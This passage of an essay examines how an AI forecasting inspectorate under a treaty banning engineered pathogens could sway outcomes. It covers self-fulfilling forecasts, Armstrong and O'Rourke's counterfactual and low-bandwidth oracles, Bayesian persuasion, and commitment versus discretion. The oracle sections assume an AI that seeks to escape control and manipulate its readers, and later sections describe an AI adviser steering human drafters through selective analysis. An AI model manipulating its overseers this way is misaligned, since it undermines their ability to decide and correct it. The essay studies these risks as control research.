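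Oesterheld and colleagues also examine training methods that repeatedly adjust the forecast to fit the outcome, treating the outcome as fixed during each adjustment. These methods lead to self-consistent forecasts without giving the system any preference among them, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the treaty example, a system that starts at 45 percent moves to 30 and then settles at 10, while one that starts at 55 moves to 70 and settles at 90. The system has no political aim, but what happens to the ban depends on a starting value that somebody had to set.

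### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose the counterfactual oracle, which ignores the effect of its answers. They pessimistically assume that the oracle has the goal of escaping human control and is clever enough to manipulate anyone who reads its answers. The design gives it no incentive to manipulate them.

Each answer the oracle gives has a small random chance of staying hidden. Nobody ever reads a hidden answer, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. If the answer isn't hidden, the operators give the oracle a score of zero and switch it off before they read anything. The oracle can therefore earn a nonzero score only when its answer influenced nobody. Its best forecast of a quantity F is E(F | hidden), the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the forecast.

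Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned between 0 and 25. If the forecast was public, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. Training reduced the network's error to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

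Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast x, which the company's earnings would match exactly after publication, must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5.

The rules "forecast what would happen if you said nothing" and "publish the number that will turn out right" both look impartial, and neither favours any company by name, but the company earns 7.8 under one and 10.5 under the other. Only one self-consistent forecast exists in this case, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

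Under the counterfactual rule, the authority publishes a number that everyone knows will be wrong. Readers can't just correct it, because if they work out that the company will earn 7.8 and act on that figure, it will earn 8.88 instead. If they keep correcting, they approach 10.5. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects more generally that anyone who reads such a forecast knows its premise is false, so the forecast describes the wrong situation whenever the outcome depends on what readers believe.

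In the treaty example, the error can be large. If the inspectorate estimates that 45 percent of states would leave without a forecast and publishes that figure, 30 percent leave. If it estimates and publishes 55 percent, 70 percent leave. A ten-point difference in the estimate produces a forty-point difference in the result.

It is also hard to keep a forecast hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when an answer is hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and account for the second answer's influence. Hudson and Treutlein think people would want the answer and would ask again, perhaps in other words. They also note that two counterfactual oracles run by different companies would each assume that people could read the other's forecast. Each would adjust to the other, so the pair could still reach a self-consistent forecast.

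A reader of *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, suggested that the oracle also assume all its future answers would stay hidden. The reply was that the oracle would then describe a very unlikely world in which its users had become thoroughly frustrated. An inspectorate built this way would base every forecast on a world in which it had stopped publishing and governments were wondering why.

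### Counting the permitted messages

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* is the low-bandwidth oracle, which may answer only from a fixed list. People do read its answers, so it can still influence events, but it can't compose a persuasive message. The designers also score each answer separately, so the oracle has no reason to spread a harmful message across several harmless answers.

The length of the list roughly measures how much discretion the authority has left. An authority that can publish any whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 possible messages, or about 6.7 bits of choice, where one bit is a choice between two options. If it may publish only self-consistent forecasts, it has three possible messages in the treaty example, or about 1.6 bits, and a rule that selects one of the three removes that remaining choice.

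The measure has to cover a whole series of messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case in which five-bit answers are safe but somebody combines two of them to choose among 1,024 possibilities. The combined message may be dangerous. An inspectorate that made one free yes-or-no choice in each monthly notice could send any of 4,096 sequences in a year.

Even a choice between a few messages can have high stakes, however. Suppose the inspectorate may publish only "fewer than half will leave" or "more than half will leave", and governments read these as 25 and 75 percent. Whichever statement it publishes will come true, so this one-bit choice decides whether the ban survives. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. They consider the worst questions to be those where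 the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, as the inspectorate can here.

### Conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues restore a unique correct answer by making the forecast conditional. In their Covid example, no single probability of a surge is right, but "a surge without distancing, no surge with it" is right whatever the government decides. The forecast affects cases only through the decision on distancing, and the conditional forecast covers both decisions. The researchers prove that the causal diagram alone cannot guarantee that a correct forecast exists unless the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's projections have the same form, giving future temperatures under various pollution scenarios.

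The inspectorate could announce that 10 percent of the other members will leave if the three largest stay, and 90 percent if those three leave. This conditional forecast works only if the other governments base their decisions on what those three do and ignore the forecast. If they also react to the forecast directly, publishing it still changes how many of them leave.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the possible conditions occurs. An inspectorate that wanted to save the ban could exaggerate the collapse that would follow if the large members left. If this frightened them into staying, nobody could test the claim. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules don't generally prevent such misreporting, even when the condition is well chosen. They propose either tying the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's interests or basing it on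 an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes it produced.

The choice of conditions can be political too. Even an accurate forecast of how well a country would comply with the ban under each of its three parties would amount to a voting recommendation if published nine days before an election. A disclosure rule would have to fix the list of conditions in advance and, ideally, exclude election results from it.

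### Publishing only the evidence

The inspectorate could publish no forecasts, only facts, such as how many parliaments have debated leaving the ban and how many governments have stopped paying their contributions. It would then not have to choose among self-consistent forecasts, and outsiders could check each fact.

But governments would still form expectations about each other and act on them. Those with large intelligence services would make better forecasts, and some would publish forecasts designed to help their own side. Without a trusted number to counter it, a rumour that 70 percent of states were leaving could cause the collapse just as well as an official forecast. The inspectorate would also need a fixed list of facts to report, because otherwise it could choose the ones that suggested survival or collapse.

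Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on the authority's mandate. Enforcing a ban on pathogens requires findings about laboratories, and these don't depend on a forecast of how many states will leave. An authority that planned vaccine production could hardly do its job without forecasts.

### Fixing a rule for selecting the forecast

If the treaty requires a single official forecast, the inspectorate needs a rule for choosing among the self-consistent ones. The table shows the results of several possible rules in the treaty example, for two estimates of the share of states that would leave if nobody read a forecast. It includes the unread forecast for comparison.

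| Rule | If the unread forecast is 45% | If the unread forecast is 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the unread forecast | Publishes 45%, and 30% leave | Publishes 55%, and 70% leave |
| Publish the lowest self-consistent forecast | 10% leave | 10% leave |
| Publish the highest | 90% leave | 90% leave |
| Publish the one closest to the unread forecast | 50% leave | 50% leave |
| Start from the unread forecast and revise until it stops changing | 10% leave | 90% leave |

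Each of these rules removes the inspectorate's choice at the time of disclosure, and each can be worded to sound neutral. But their results range from a nearly intact treaty to a nearly empty one, depending on the rule.

Heitzig's paper comes closest to a precommitted disclosure rule, because Heitzig accepts that forecasts will influence people and tries only to keep the system from choosing among forecasts. The system reports a set of values instead of a single number. If readers narrow the set to any part of it and act on that part, the result must still lie within the set, and each value in the set must be a result that acting on some part would produce. The system reports the smallest set that meets both conditions. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists, and that it contains only one number when the forecast has no influence.

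In the simplest version, the answer is an interval from the unread forecast to the value where repeated revision stops. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the result and announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those its individual values would provoke. The inspectorate would then report "10 to 45 percent" if its unread forecast was 45 percent, and "55 to 90 percent" if it was 55 percent.

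Readers may find such ranges too wide to be useful, and the ranges can leave out other forecasts that would have come true. Heitzig gives the example of a start-up whose investors read a forecast of its success. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent are all self-consistent, and the forecast would be 40 percent if the investors didn't read it. The smallest set contains the values from 10 to about 26 percent and some scattered points above them, but neither 80 nor 90. A more even-handed version has to include all three self-consistent forecasts, so it runs from 10 to 90 percent and tells the founder very little. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

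A rule can also contain an explicit preference about outcomes. Heitzig, Bengio and colleagues (2026), who are designing a purely predictive "Scientist AI", want any choice among self-consistent forecasts to follow written, auditable criteria. One criterion they suggest is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. For the inspectorate, this would presumably mean always publishing 10 percent. That writes a political aim into the rule, even if many people would welcome the result, and it suits the inspectorate, which has no mandate without the ban. The rule might also stop working, because R depends on how far governments believe the forecast, and they may stop believing an authority whose rule is to predict the treaty's survival whenever that prediction could come true.

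All these selection rules require the inspectorate to estimate R. Only the published forecast can be compared with an outcome, so nobody can directly check the inspectorate's estimates of what would have happened if it had published a different one. Under the rule of repeated revision, moving the unread forecast from 49 to 51 percent changes the published forecast from 10 to 90 percent. A slight political preference could easily shift the estimate by two points without anyone noticing. The disclosure rule could therefore forbid a single forecast whenever such a small change in the estimate would alter the answer, and require the inspectorate to publish only the evidence and the conditional forecasts on its fixed list.

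## Choosing the rule as a way to exert influence

Thresholds, calendars and rules for selecting a forecast can sound neutral and still help some people and harm others. Someone has to choose them, and may do so for political reasons.

The objection is that precommitment can move political intent from the statement to the rule without removing it. Whoever writes a disclosure rule can foresee some of its political effects. Because several rules are usually defensible and their effects differ, the writer can pick one for its effects and defend it on other grounds. The rule then produces those effects without anyone choosing a statement. The same test for intent applies to the writer, except that it considers the rules the writer rejected instead of rejected statements.

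How much the writer of a rule can foresee depends on when the rule is written. If the inspectorate's estimate for the laboratory in the election case is already 80 percent, a writer who sets the threshold at 85 is choosing silence about that laboratory. Setting the rule before any case is known prevents this. But a writer who knows nothing about any future case may still know that one rule will win public support for action more often than another. A well-known result in economics shows that this influence over averages can be strong.

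### A rule that persuades people who understand it

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether one person can change another's decision by choosing what information the other will receive, even if the other knows the purpose and draws correct conclusions from the information. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

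The same problem can arise for the inspectorate. Suppose it wants public backing for forced inspections whether or not the suspects are guilty, perhaps because inspections justify its budget. The public backs an inspection if it thinks a violation is at least 50 percent likely. Before any alert, everyone puts the probability of a violation at 30 percent. The inspectorate publishes a rule for issuing alerts and follows it exactly.

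If the rule discloses the truth in every case, the public backs an inspection in the 30 percent of cases where there is a violation. Now suppose the rule issues an alert in every case of violation and also in 3/7 of innocent cases, for example because it relies on a test that mistakes some harmless strains for forbidden ones. Out of 100 suspects, 30 are violators, and all of them produce alerts. Of the 70 innocent suspects, 30 produce alerts and 40 do not. The public therefore sees 60 alerts, of which half are right:

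P(violation | alert) = 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

That is just enough for the public to back all 60 inspections. Everyone knows that 70 of the suspects are innocent and that the inspectorate wrote the rule to win support, and nobody has reasoned incorrectly.

No rule can win backing in more than 60 percent of cases. Correct reasoning requires only that people's beliefs average out to the 30 percent they started with, as they do under the persuasive rule: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. To win backing in a share q of cases, a rule must raise belief to at least 50 percent in that share. So 0.5 × q cannot exceed 0.3, and q cannot exceed 0.6. Full disclosure makes the public certain of guilt in 30 cases, when 50 percent would have been enough. The persuasive rule raises belief only to 50 percent, so it can do this in twice as many cases.

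| Rule | Belief after an alert | Belief after no alert | Cases in which the public backs action | Cases in which the public decides correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish nothing | No alerts | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Disclose the truth | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Alert on all violators and 3/7 of innocents | 50% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Alert on all violators and half of innocents | 46% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

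The last column counts a decision as correct if the public backs action against a violator or declines to back it against an innocent laboratory. Under the persuasive rule, the public decides correctly no more often than if it had heard nothing. A designer who wanted to protect the suspects could keep them completely safe by choosing the first or the last rule.

The inspectorate needs a binding rule to persuade people in this way. If it could issue alerts as it pleased, it would issue one in all 100 cases. Alerts would then carry no information, so the public's estimate would stay at 30 percent and the public would never back an inspection. The precommitment that the proposal relies on to remove political intent therefore makes this form of influence possible.

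Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer can gain by choosing the disclosure rule whenever the audience would not otherwise do what the designer wants and small changes in belief would leave its decision unchanged. If support rose in exact proportion to belief, average support would be the same under every rule. Voters differ in how much evidence they demand, so support may well rise fairly smoothly with belief. But elections, parliamentary votes and treaty councils decide yes or no by whether support reaches a fixed threshold, so the designer can choose a rule aimed at reaching it.

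Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under the rule that best serves the designer, the audience is certain it is right whenever it does what the designer least wants, and is effectively indifferent between two actions whenever it remains uncertain. An auditor could look for signs of such a rule, namely alerts that are barely convincing enough to win support combined with silences that give complete reassurance. This pattern would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because an honest rule writer who thought missing a violator was far worse than making a false accusation might choose a similar rule, as with the loose detector threshold discussed earlier.

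### What happened when people played the game

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested how commitment changes what a self-interested sender reveals, with 384 undergraduates divided among six versions of a game. A computer draws a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's actual colour. A red ball therefore stands for a violation, with a starting probability of 33 percent.

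The sender first announced a rule that gave the chance of each message for each ball colour. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The message came from the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, and otherwise from the revised one. Both players knew this probability. In half the versions, the sender could say "red" about a blue ball. In the other half, the sender had to tell the truth or send a blank message. Each participant played one version for 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis used the last ten rounds.

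The researchers measured how much information the messages conveyed as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal everything.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages may be false, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Messages may be false, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
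| Messages must be true, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Messages must be true, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Commitment led senders to convey more information when messages could be false and less when they had to be true, as the theory predicts. If lying is possible, a sender who can revise the rule will always say "red", so receivers learn nothing, and commitment makes the sender believable. A sender who can revise the rule but cannot lie will always reveal a red ball, so a blank message means the ball is blue. With commitment, that sender can promise to send a blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones, so a blank means a 50 percent chance of red.

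The participants' behaviour within a single version fits this account. At 80 percent commitment with lying allowed, the announced rules scored 0.43 and the secret revisions 0.02. When messages had to be true, the announced rules scored 0.83 and the revisions 0.99.

A binding rule therefore helps the public most if the inspectorate issues bare verdicts that nobody can check. If outsiders know it holds evidence they could verify, their suspicion alone might force it to reveal more than a cleverly written rule would. In practice, outsiders often don't know what evidence the inspectorate holds, so suspicion will put less pressure on it than it did in the laboratory.

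With full commitment, the two kinds of message should have been equally informative, but the scores were 0.77 for messages that had to be true and 0.34 for those that did not. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if they could not commit. When messages had to be true, this mistake led them to disclose more than their interests required. The inspectorate's designers should not count on the same mistake, since an AI system that can work out the best rule has no obvious reason to make it. But the gap is still a reason to require the inspectorate to publish checkable evidence with its verdicts.

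Real audiences also reason less exactly than the theory assumes. In an earlier version of the study, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) ran the prosecutor's game with 70 people, full commitment and no blank messages. Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the probability of red given the evidence was 50 percent or more, and 11 percent when it was lower. With such receivers, the sender's best rule was slightly more truthful than in theory, but it still hid part of the truth.

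### When the audience doubts that the authority obeys its rule

So far, the public has trusted the inspectorate to follow its rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies what happens when someone may tamper with the report. In the paper's example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 units if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75 percent, nothing if it thinks the chance is 25 percent or less, and 1 unit in between.

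If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader's best choice is a report that is right three times out of four. Good reports bring an investment of 2 and bad ones an investment of 1, so the average is 1.5. The firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report.

Suppose the bank resists pressure only two-thirds of the time, and otherwise publishes whatever the leader wants. The firm would no longer trust a good report enough to make a large investment, so the leader has to commission a report that reveals the truth completely. The bank then publishes good news in every good economy and in a third of bad ones. Good news still means a 75 percent chance of a good economy, because 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. The firm gains from the bank's weakness because the leader has to compensate with better information.

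If the bank's reliability falls slightly below two in three, no report can persuade the firm to make a large investment. The leader then does best by revealing nothing and accepting an investment of 1, which returns the firm's profit to 0.25. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the designer could have gained from persuasion, such a collapse can occur at some level of credibility and some starting belief.

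Perfect compliance is thus worth having only if the rule is good. Locks and audits that guarantee the inspectorate follows its rule would also guarantee that a rule written to manipulate the public succeeds. Doubt about whether the inspectorate complies is a poor substitute for good design, however, because slightly too much doubt leaves people with no information at all.

### Judges and legislators

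The objection assumes that a political reason is as bad in the choice of a rule as in the choice of a statement. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls gave grounds for treating the two differently by separating the justification of a practice from the justification of an action within it. If a boy asks why J went to jail yesterday, his father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father answers that it protects people. The first answer gives the kind of reason a judge uses, based on what J did, and the second gives the kind a legislator uses, based on what the law will achieve.

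Promising works in the same way. Promises benefit society because they let people plan around what others will do. That benefit would be lost if people could break any promise whenever breaking it seemed best on the whole. Good consequences justify the practice, even though the practice doesn't let a promiser justify breaking a promise by appealing to good consequences in general.

On this view, the inspectorate can fully answer "Why did you publish on Monday?" by pointing to the rule. "Why 75 percent?" is a question for the people who wrote the rule. They ought to consider its consequences, including some political ones, such as whether false accusations would destroy public trust. So political considerations in the choice of rule don't by themselves show that the proposal has failed.

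Rawls's account also explains why the inspectorate should not treat its rule as a rule of thumb. On what he calls the "summary" view, a rule records what has usually worked best, and anyone may set it aside when a case looks different. On the "practice" view, the rule defines what a person is doing. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has not understood baseball. An inspectorate with a summary rule would drop it whenever its forecast favored breaking it, and would again be choosing statements for their effects.

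But Rawls was defending rules that a legislator chooses for the good of society, whereas the persuasive alert rule serves its designer and leaves the public no better informed for practical purposes than silence would. Rawls suggests exposing such designs by openly describing the institution they would create. His example is "telishment", in which officials may secretly arrange the conviction of an innocent man when they think it will deter crime. Once people knew of the institution, they could never tell whether a convict was guilty, and nobody could check the officials. Letting the inspectorate time its findings for the public good fails in the same way, since readers would not know whether a finding had appeared because it was due or because it was useful.

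The persuasive rule is harder to expose because it operates openly. Rawls's argument also relies on separate offices. He notes that a person who begins to question the rules of a practice has moved into a different office, that of a reformer. If the inspectorate both applies its rule and writes the next one, it can switch between the two offices whenever it forecasts a benefit from doing so.

### Rules that hide who will gain

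Lawyers have long tried to keep self-interest out of rule-making by making it hard for rule-makers to tell whom a rule will help. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own identity. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, explains that because actual legislators know who they are, constitutions usually instead make it uncertain which side will gain from a decision.

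Prospective rules apply only to future events. Congress can settle the order of presidential succession before the office is vacant, when legislators cannot yet be sure which candidate a given order will favour. A prospective disclosure rule would cover only evidence that the inspectorate collects after the rule takes effect.

A rule must also be general. Vermeule imagines a statute that puts to death "anyone named Vermeule" who steals in the future, when only one person has that name. The statute is prospective, but its author knows whom it threatens. A disclosure rule could have the same defect even if its wording is neutral. For example, a rule that covered only "state laboratories with more than 500 staff" might apply to a single country.

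Durable rules bind their authors in situations they can't foresee. A senator who stretches the grounds for impeaching the other party's president may later see that party use the same interpretation. Vermeule doubts that this prospect restrains them well. People who care mainly about the near future will take the immediate gain, and at the American constitutional convention of 1787, delegates from large and small states often pursued short-term interests despite appeals to their descendants' welfare. Authors can also write a decision so narrowly that it will never bind them again. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the presidential election of 2000, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances".

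Delaying when a rule takes effect deals with short-sightedness more directly, because the rule can't change anything in the near future. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution postpones changes in legislators' pay until after the next election of representatives. Legislators who expect to lose their seats would otherwise be especially keen on an immediate rise. With the delay, they would be voting the money to their successors, who may be their rivals.

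These devices have drawbacks. Rule-makers who cannot tell whom a rule will affect also know less about whether it will work. Vermeule adds that self-interest gives officials a reason to act, so removing it may leave them inactive. He thinks this helps to explain why the US Constitution imposes more such rules on Congress, which the framers feared would do too much, than on the president or the courts. In the inspectorate's case, probably nobody would bother to update the disclosure rule when detection methods improved.

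### How far a strong predictor can see

All of these devices depend on the limits of human foresight, so a system that predicts much better than people might get around them. But some limits apply to every predictor. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. More intelligence cannot remove the problem, because no measurement is perfectly precise and even atomic-scale uncertainty eventually grows large enough to matter.

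When errors grow exponentially, more precise data extends a forecast only a little. If an initial error e doubles every T days, it reaches e × 2^(t/T) after t days. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays any given level of error by only about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. If errors in a political forecast doubled every month, data a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by ten months. Nobody has shown that elections behave like this, and Heninger and Johnson say that such claims are harder to prove for messy real systems than for simple ones. But we can reasonably doubt that any system could name the winner of an election twelve years away, when the candidates are still at school.

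A rule's designer may be able to exert influence without knowing who will win, though. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its exact course cannot, just as climate is easier to forecast than weather. With a delay of twelve years, the designer could not predict which party will govern a country, but could probably predict that the country will still have many state laboratories and open records that make violations easier to detect than in a closed dictatorship. A threshold that favors closed states today would probably still favor them then. Statistical forecasts can also fail, for instance if a system can settle into several quite different patterns, and a treaty that may either hold or collapse could be such a system.

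Delay offers even less protection against the inspectorate's interest in winning support for itself. A legislator may lose office before the rule takes effect, but the inspectorate expects to still be in place. The persuasive alert rule wins backing in 60 cases out of 100 instead of 30, and its designer needs to know only the starting probability and the level at which the public is convinced. Neither number depends on who governs, so a veil that hides the parties does not change this calculation.

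Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post objected that a capable agent can steer events instead of predicting them. An expert pinball player cannot forecast the ball's whole path, but keeps it where the flippers can control it. Another commenter replied that steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention, and that influence fades once contact is lost. This is one reason to favor precommitment. An inspectorate that chose each statement freely could adjust its steering every month, whereas one that may only choose a rule, and must then wait years, can intervene only once. That holds only if it cannot keep steering through another channel, such as private briefings.

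### Who should write the rule

The most obvious reply to the objection is to have humans write the rule, because they foresee less. This helps against designs that rely on long, detailed forecasts, but not against the persuasive alert rule, which any competent pollster could help design. Human drafters also have party loyalties and career interests. Besides veils, Vermeule describes conflict-of-interest rules, which prevent decision-makers from benefiting from their decisions. In 1791, the French assembly drafting a constitution adopted Robespierre's proposal to bar its members from the first legislature elected under it, so that they would have no personal reason to give that legislature excessive powers. Drafters of the disclosure rule could accept a similar ten-year ban on holding office in the inspectorate or a member government, but their friendships and convictions could still influence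 what they write.

James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, thought it impractical to remove self-interest at its source and preferred to set interests against each other. The alert example shows how well this can work if each side may add disclosures to the rule but not remove any. Under the persuasive rule, the public sees 60 alerts, half of which are right. A drafter who opposes inspections could add a test that identifies one violator. The other 59 alerts would then contain 29 violators, or 49 percent, and the public would back only the inspection of the identified violator, instead of all 60. A drafter who favours inspections could respond by adding a test that clears one innocent laboratory. That would leave 58 alerts with 29 violators, and the public would back those 58 inspections as well as the one already certain. Each side can keep upsetting the other's design until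 the rule reaches full disclosure, identifying every violator and every innocent laboratory, which is the only point at which neither side gains by adding more.

The example works only if the drafters have opposed interests and every relevant interest is represented. Governments disagree about much, but they all own laboratories that the inspectorate might name, so they may all prefer high thresholds and late publication. Parties that do not yet exist have no one to represent them in the drafting. Opponents can also trade favours. One side might accept a calendar that suits the other in return for a threshold that suits itself, and each part of the resulting rule would then have a political purpose. To limit such deals, the drafting body would need to include representatives of likely outbreak victims and vote on each part of the rule separately.

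### Leaving the drafters less to choose

If opposed drafters would eventually settle on full disclosure, they could start with it and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to withhold something. The inspectorate would publish its evidence and its probability for every suspect, so nobody could write a rule that pools the innocent with the guilty. This is the best single defence against the persuasive alert rule. In the example, it halves the number of inspections that the public backs and makes the public right every time.

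Full disclosure still has political effects, and a designer may choose it for those effects. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it is the designer's best choice if the designer's payoff is convex in the audience's belief, which roughly means that the payoff rises faster as belief increases. An official who gains little from mild suspicion but a great deal from near-certainty would therefore want to disclose everything. Adopting full disclosure as the default doesn't prove good motives, but it leaves the designer fewer details to adjust.

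The rule also cannot require the disclosure of all evidence. Some evidence would teach people how to make a pathogen or would identify an informant, so the rule needs exceptions, and each exception gives a biased drafter another opportunity to influence what is disclosed. The inspectorate can disclose only what it has looked for, so the rule does not solve the problem of selective investigation.

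If the rule is drawn by lot from an approved list, a drafter's preference doesn't affect which one is chosen. Vermeule finds it surprising that constitutional law hardly uses lotteries, given that courts use them to select jury pools and panels of judges. Part of the explanation may be what the political theorist Jon Elster describes as a reluctance to admit that reason cannot settle a question.

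A lottery shifts influence to whoever drafts the list of rules. If the public backs inspections in 30 percent of cases under full disclosure and 60 percent under the persuasive alert rule, a lottery between the two gives an average of 45 percent. A drafter who adds three slightly different versions of the persuasive rule raises the average to 54 percent. Giving each side an equal number of entries, and the right to strike out some of the other side's, would reduce the problem. Even then, a lottery is sensible only among options that are about equally good, such as Mondays and Thursdays, or two cut-off dates. It does not suit a choice between thresholds of 25 and 75 percent, because people who think one of them dangerous would have to accept an even chance of getting it.

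The legal scholar Akhil Amar has suggested delaying constitutional reforms for a long time after their adoption, so that the people who adopt them cannot easily favour their own descendants. Ned Foley's version, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, would create a nonpartisan "Posterity College", with members from every state, to make the idea work. A delay of decades is too dangerous for a ban on engineered pathogens. The treaty could instead bring each new disclosure rule into force after every member state has held its next scheduled election, or after six years if some states hold none, with full disclosure in the meantime. Most present governments would then not know whether they would still be in power when the rule took effect. The delay would also give losers time to repeal the rule before it applied, unless the treaty made repeal subject to the same delay.

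### When the drafters ask an AI for advice

Human drafters who want a good rule will ask how many violators each option would miss, how many innocent laboratories would face accusations, and how governments would react. The inspectorate, or another system like it, will usually have the best answers. Advising the drafters then gives it back the discretion that the disclosure rule took away, because it can choose which options to analyse, which effects to mention and how to describe them.

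The drafters are now in the same position as the public in the alert example. Suppose they will adopt a proposed rule if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be an improvement, and they initially think the chance is 30 percent. An adviser who designs the tests for such proposals, and reports every result honestly, could get 60 percent of them adopted when only 30 percent are improvements. Even if the drafters knew all this, they might have no better option than to follow the advice.

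Several advisers with opposed instructions would help for the same reason that opposed drafters do, provided that each may add tests and none may suppress them. But the advisers might still share a slant despite their instructions, and then they would not correct one another. The language models that slanted social media posts did so in consistent directions. The drafters should at least not take advice from the inspectorate itself, which has an interest in the result, and should publish all the advice they receive with the questions they asked.

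The drafters could also forbid the advisers to forecast political effects and ask them only about violators and accusations. This would prevent an adviser from openly recommending a rule for its effect on parties, but also from warning the drafters that a first-Monday schedule clashes with American federal elections. This is Vermeule's conflict between information and neutrality, and choosing a different adviser would not remove it.

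The drafters could compromise, at least on dates, by settling everything else first, drawing the calendar by lot, and only then asking an adviser whether it favours anyone. If the adviser says it does, they draw once more and keep the second result. The adviser's political forecast then controls only whether they redraw, and the adviser cannot know which calendar the second draw will produce.

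## What is lost when the authority cannot depart from the rule

Even with a carefully chosen disclosure rule, an authority will eventually face a case that the rule's designers did not expect. Suppose the inspectorate learns on a Wednesday that staff at a laboratory plan to release an engineered pathogen on Saturday. The next monthly notice is 19 days away. The rule also requires a notice within 24 hours if a test finds the pathogen outside the laboratory, but it has not left yet. An inspectorate that obeyed the rule would stay silent until after the release, while one with discretion could warn people on Wednesday.

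Economists call this a conflict between commitment and flexibility, and have studied it since the 1970s, mainly for central banks. Their results suggest why an authority should not have full discretion, and how it might be allowed to depart from its rule in an emergency without gaining that discretion.

### Why a free hand can do worse than a rule

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the natural argument for discretion fails when people act on their expectations of what an official will do. The argument is that a competent, well-meaning official can always do what a rule would have required, and can do better whenever the rule is wrong. It fails even if everyone agrees on the goal and the official knows exactly what each action will achieve.

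"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses stand there, a government does best to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may use it, so a government that decided case by case would refuse every patent, and people would have less reason to invent.

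If the inspectorate holds back findings to prevent riots, a government with a forbidden laboratory has a reason to make riots likely, for example by telling its supporters that foreign inspectors are plotting against the country. Each delay might prevent a riot, but repeated delays would encourage more threats. If the notice will appear on Monday regardless, the government cannot delay it by making threats.

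Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, calculated what discretion costs. In their model, a central bank can create more inflation than people expect, which reduces unemployment and the real value of government debt. But inflation is also harmful in itself. The cost in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b measure the harm of inflation and the benefit of a surprise. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 2, a bank that is free to choose does best with inflation of 2 percent, whatever people expect.

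| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rule binds the bank to zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The bank is free to choose, and people know it | 2% | 2% | 2 |
| The bank breaks a promise that people believed | 0% | 2% | −2 |

The free bank gets the harm of inflation without the benefit, because nobody is surprised by it. Promising zero inflation wouldn't solve this, because people know the bank would gain 2 by breaking the promise.

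Concern for its reputation might restrain the bank. Barro and Gordon assume that people who have been deceived expect the higher inflation rate for one period afterwards, which is a loss of 2 for the bank. If the bank weighs next period's losses at 90 percent of today's, it gains 2 by cheating and loses only 1.8, so it cheats. It could keep a promise of about 0.11 percent inflation, because it would gain less by breaking it. If the bank weighs next period's losses at 50 percent, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is 0.67 percent.

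### How political bias differs from inflation

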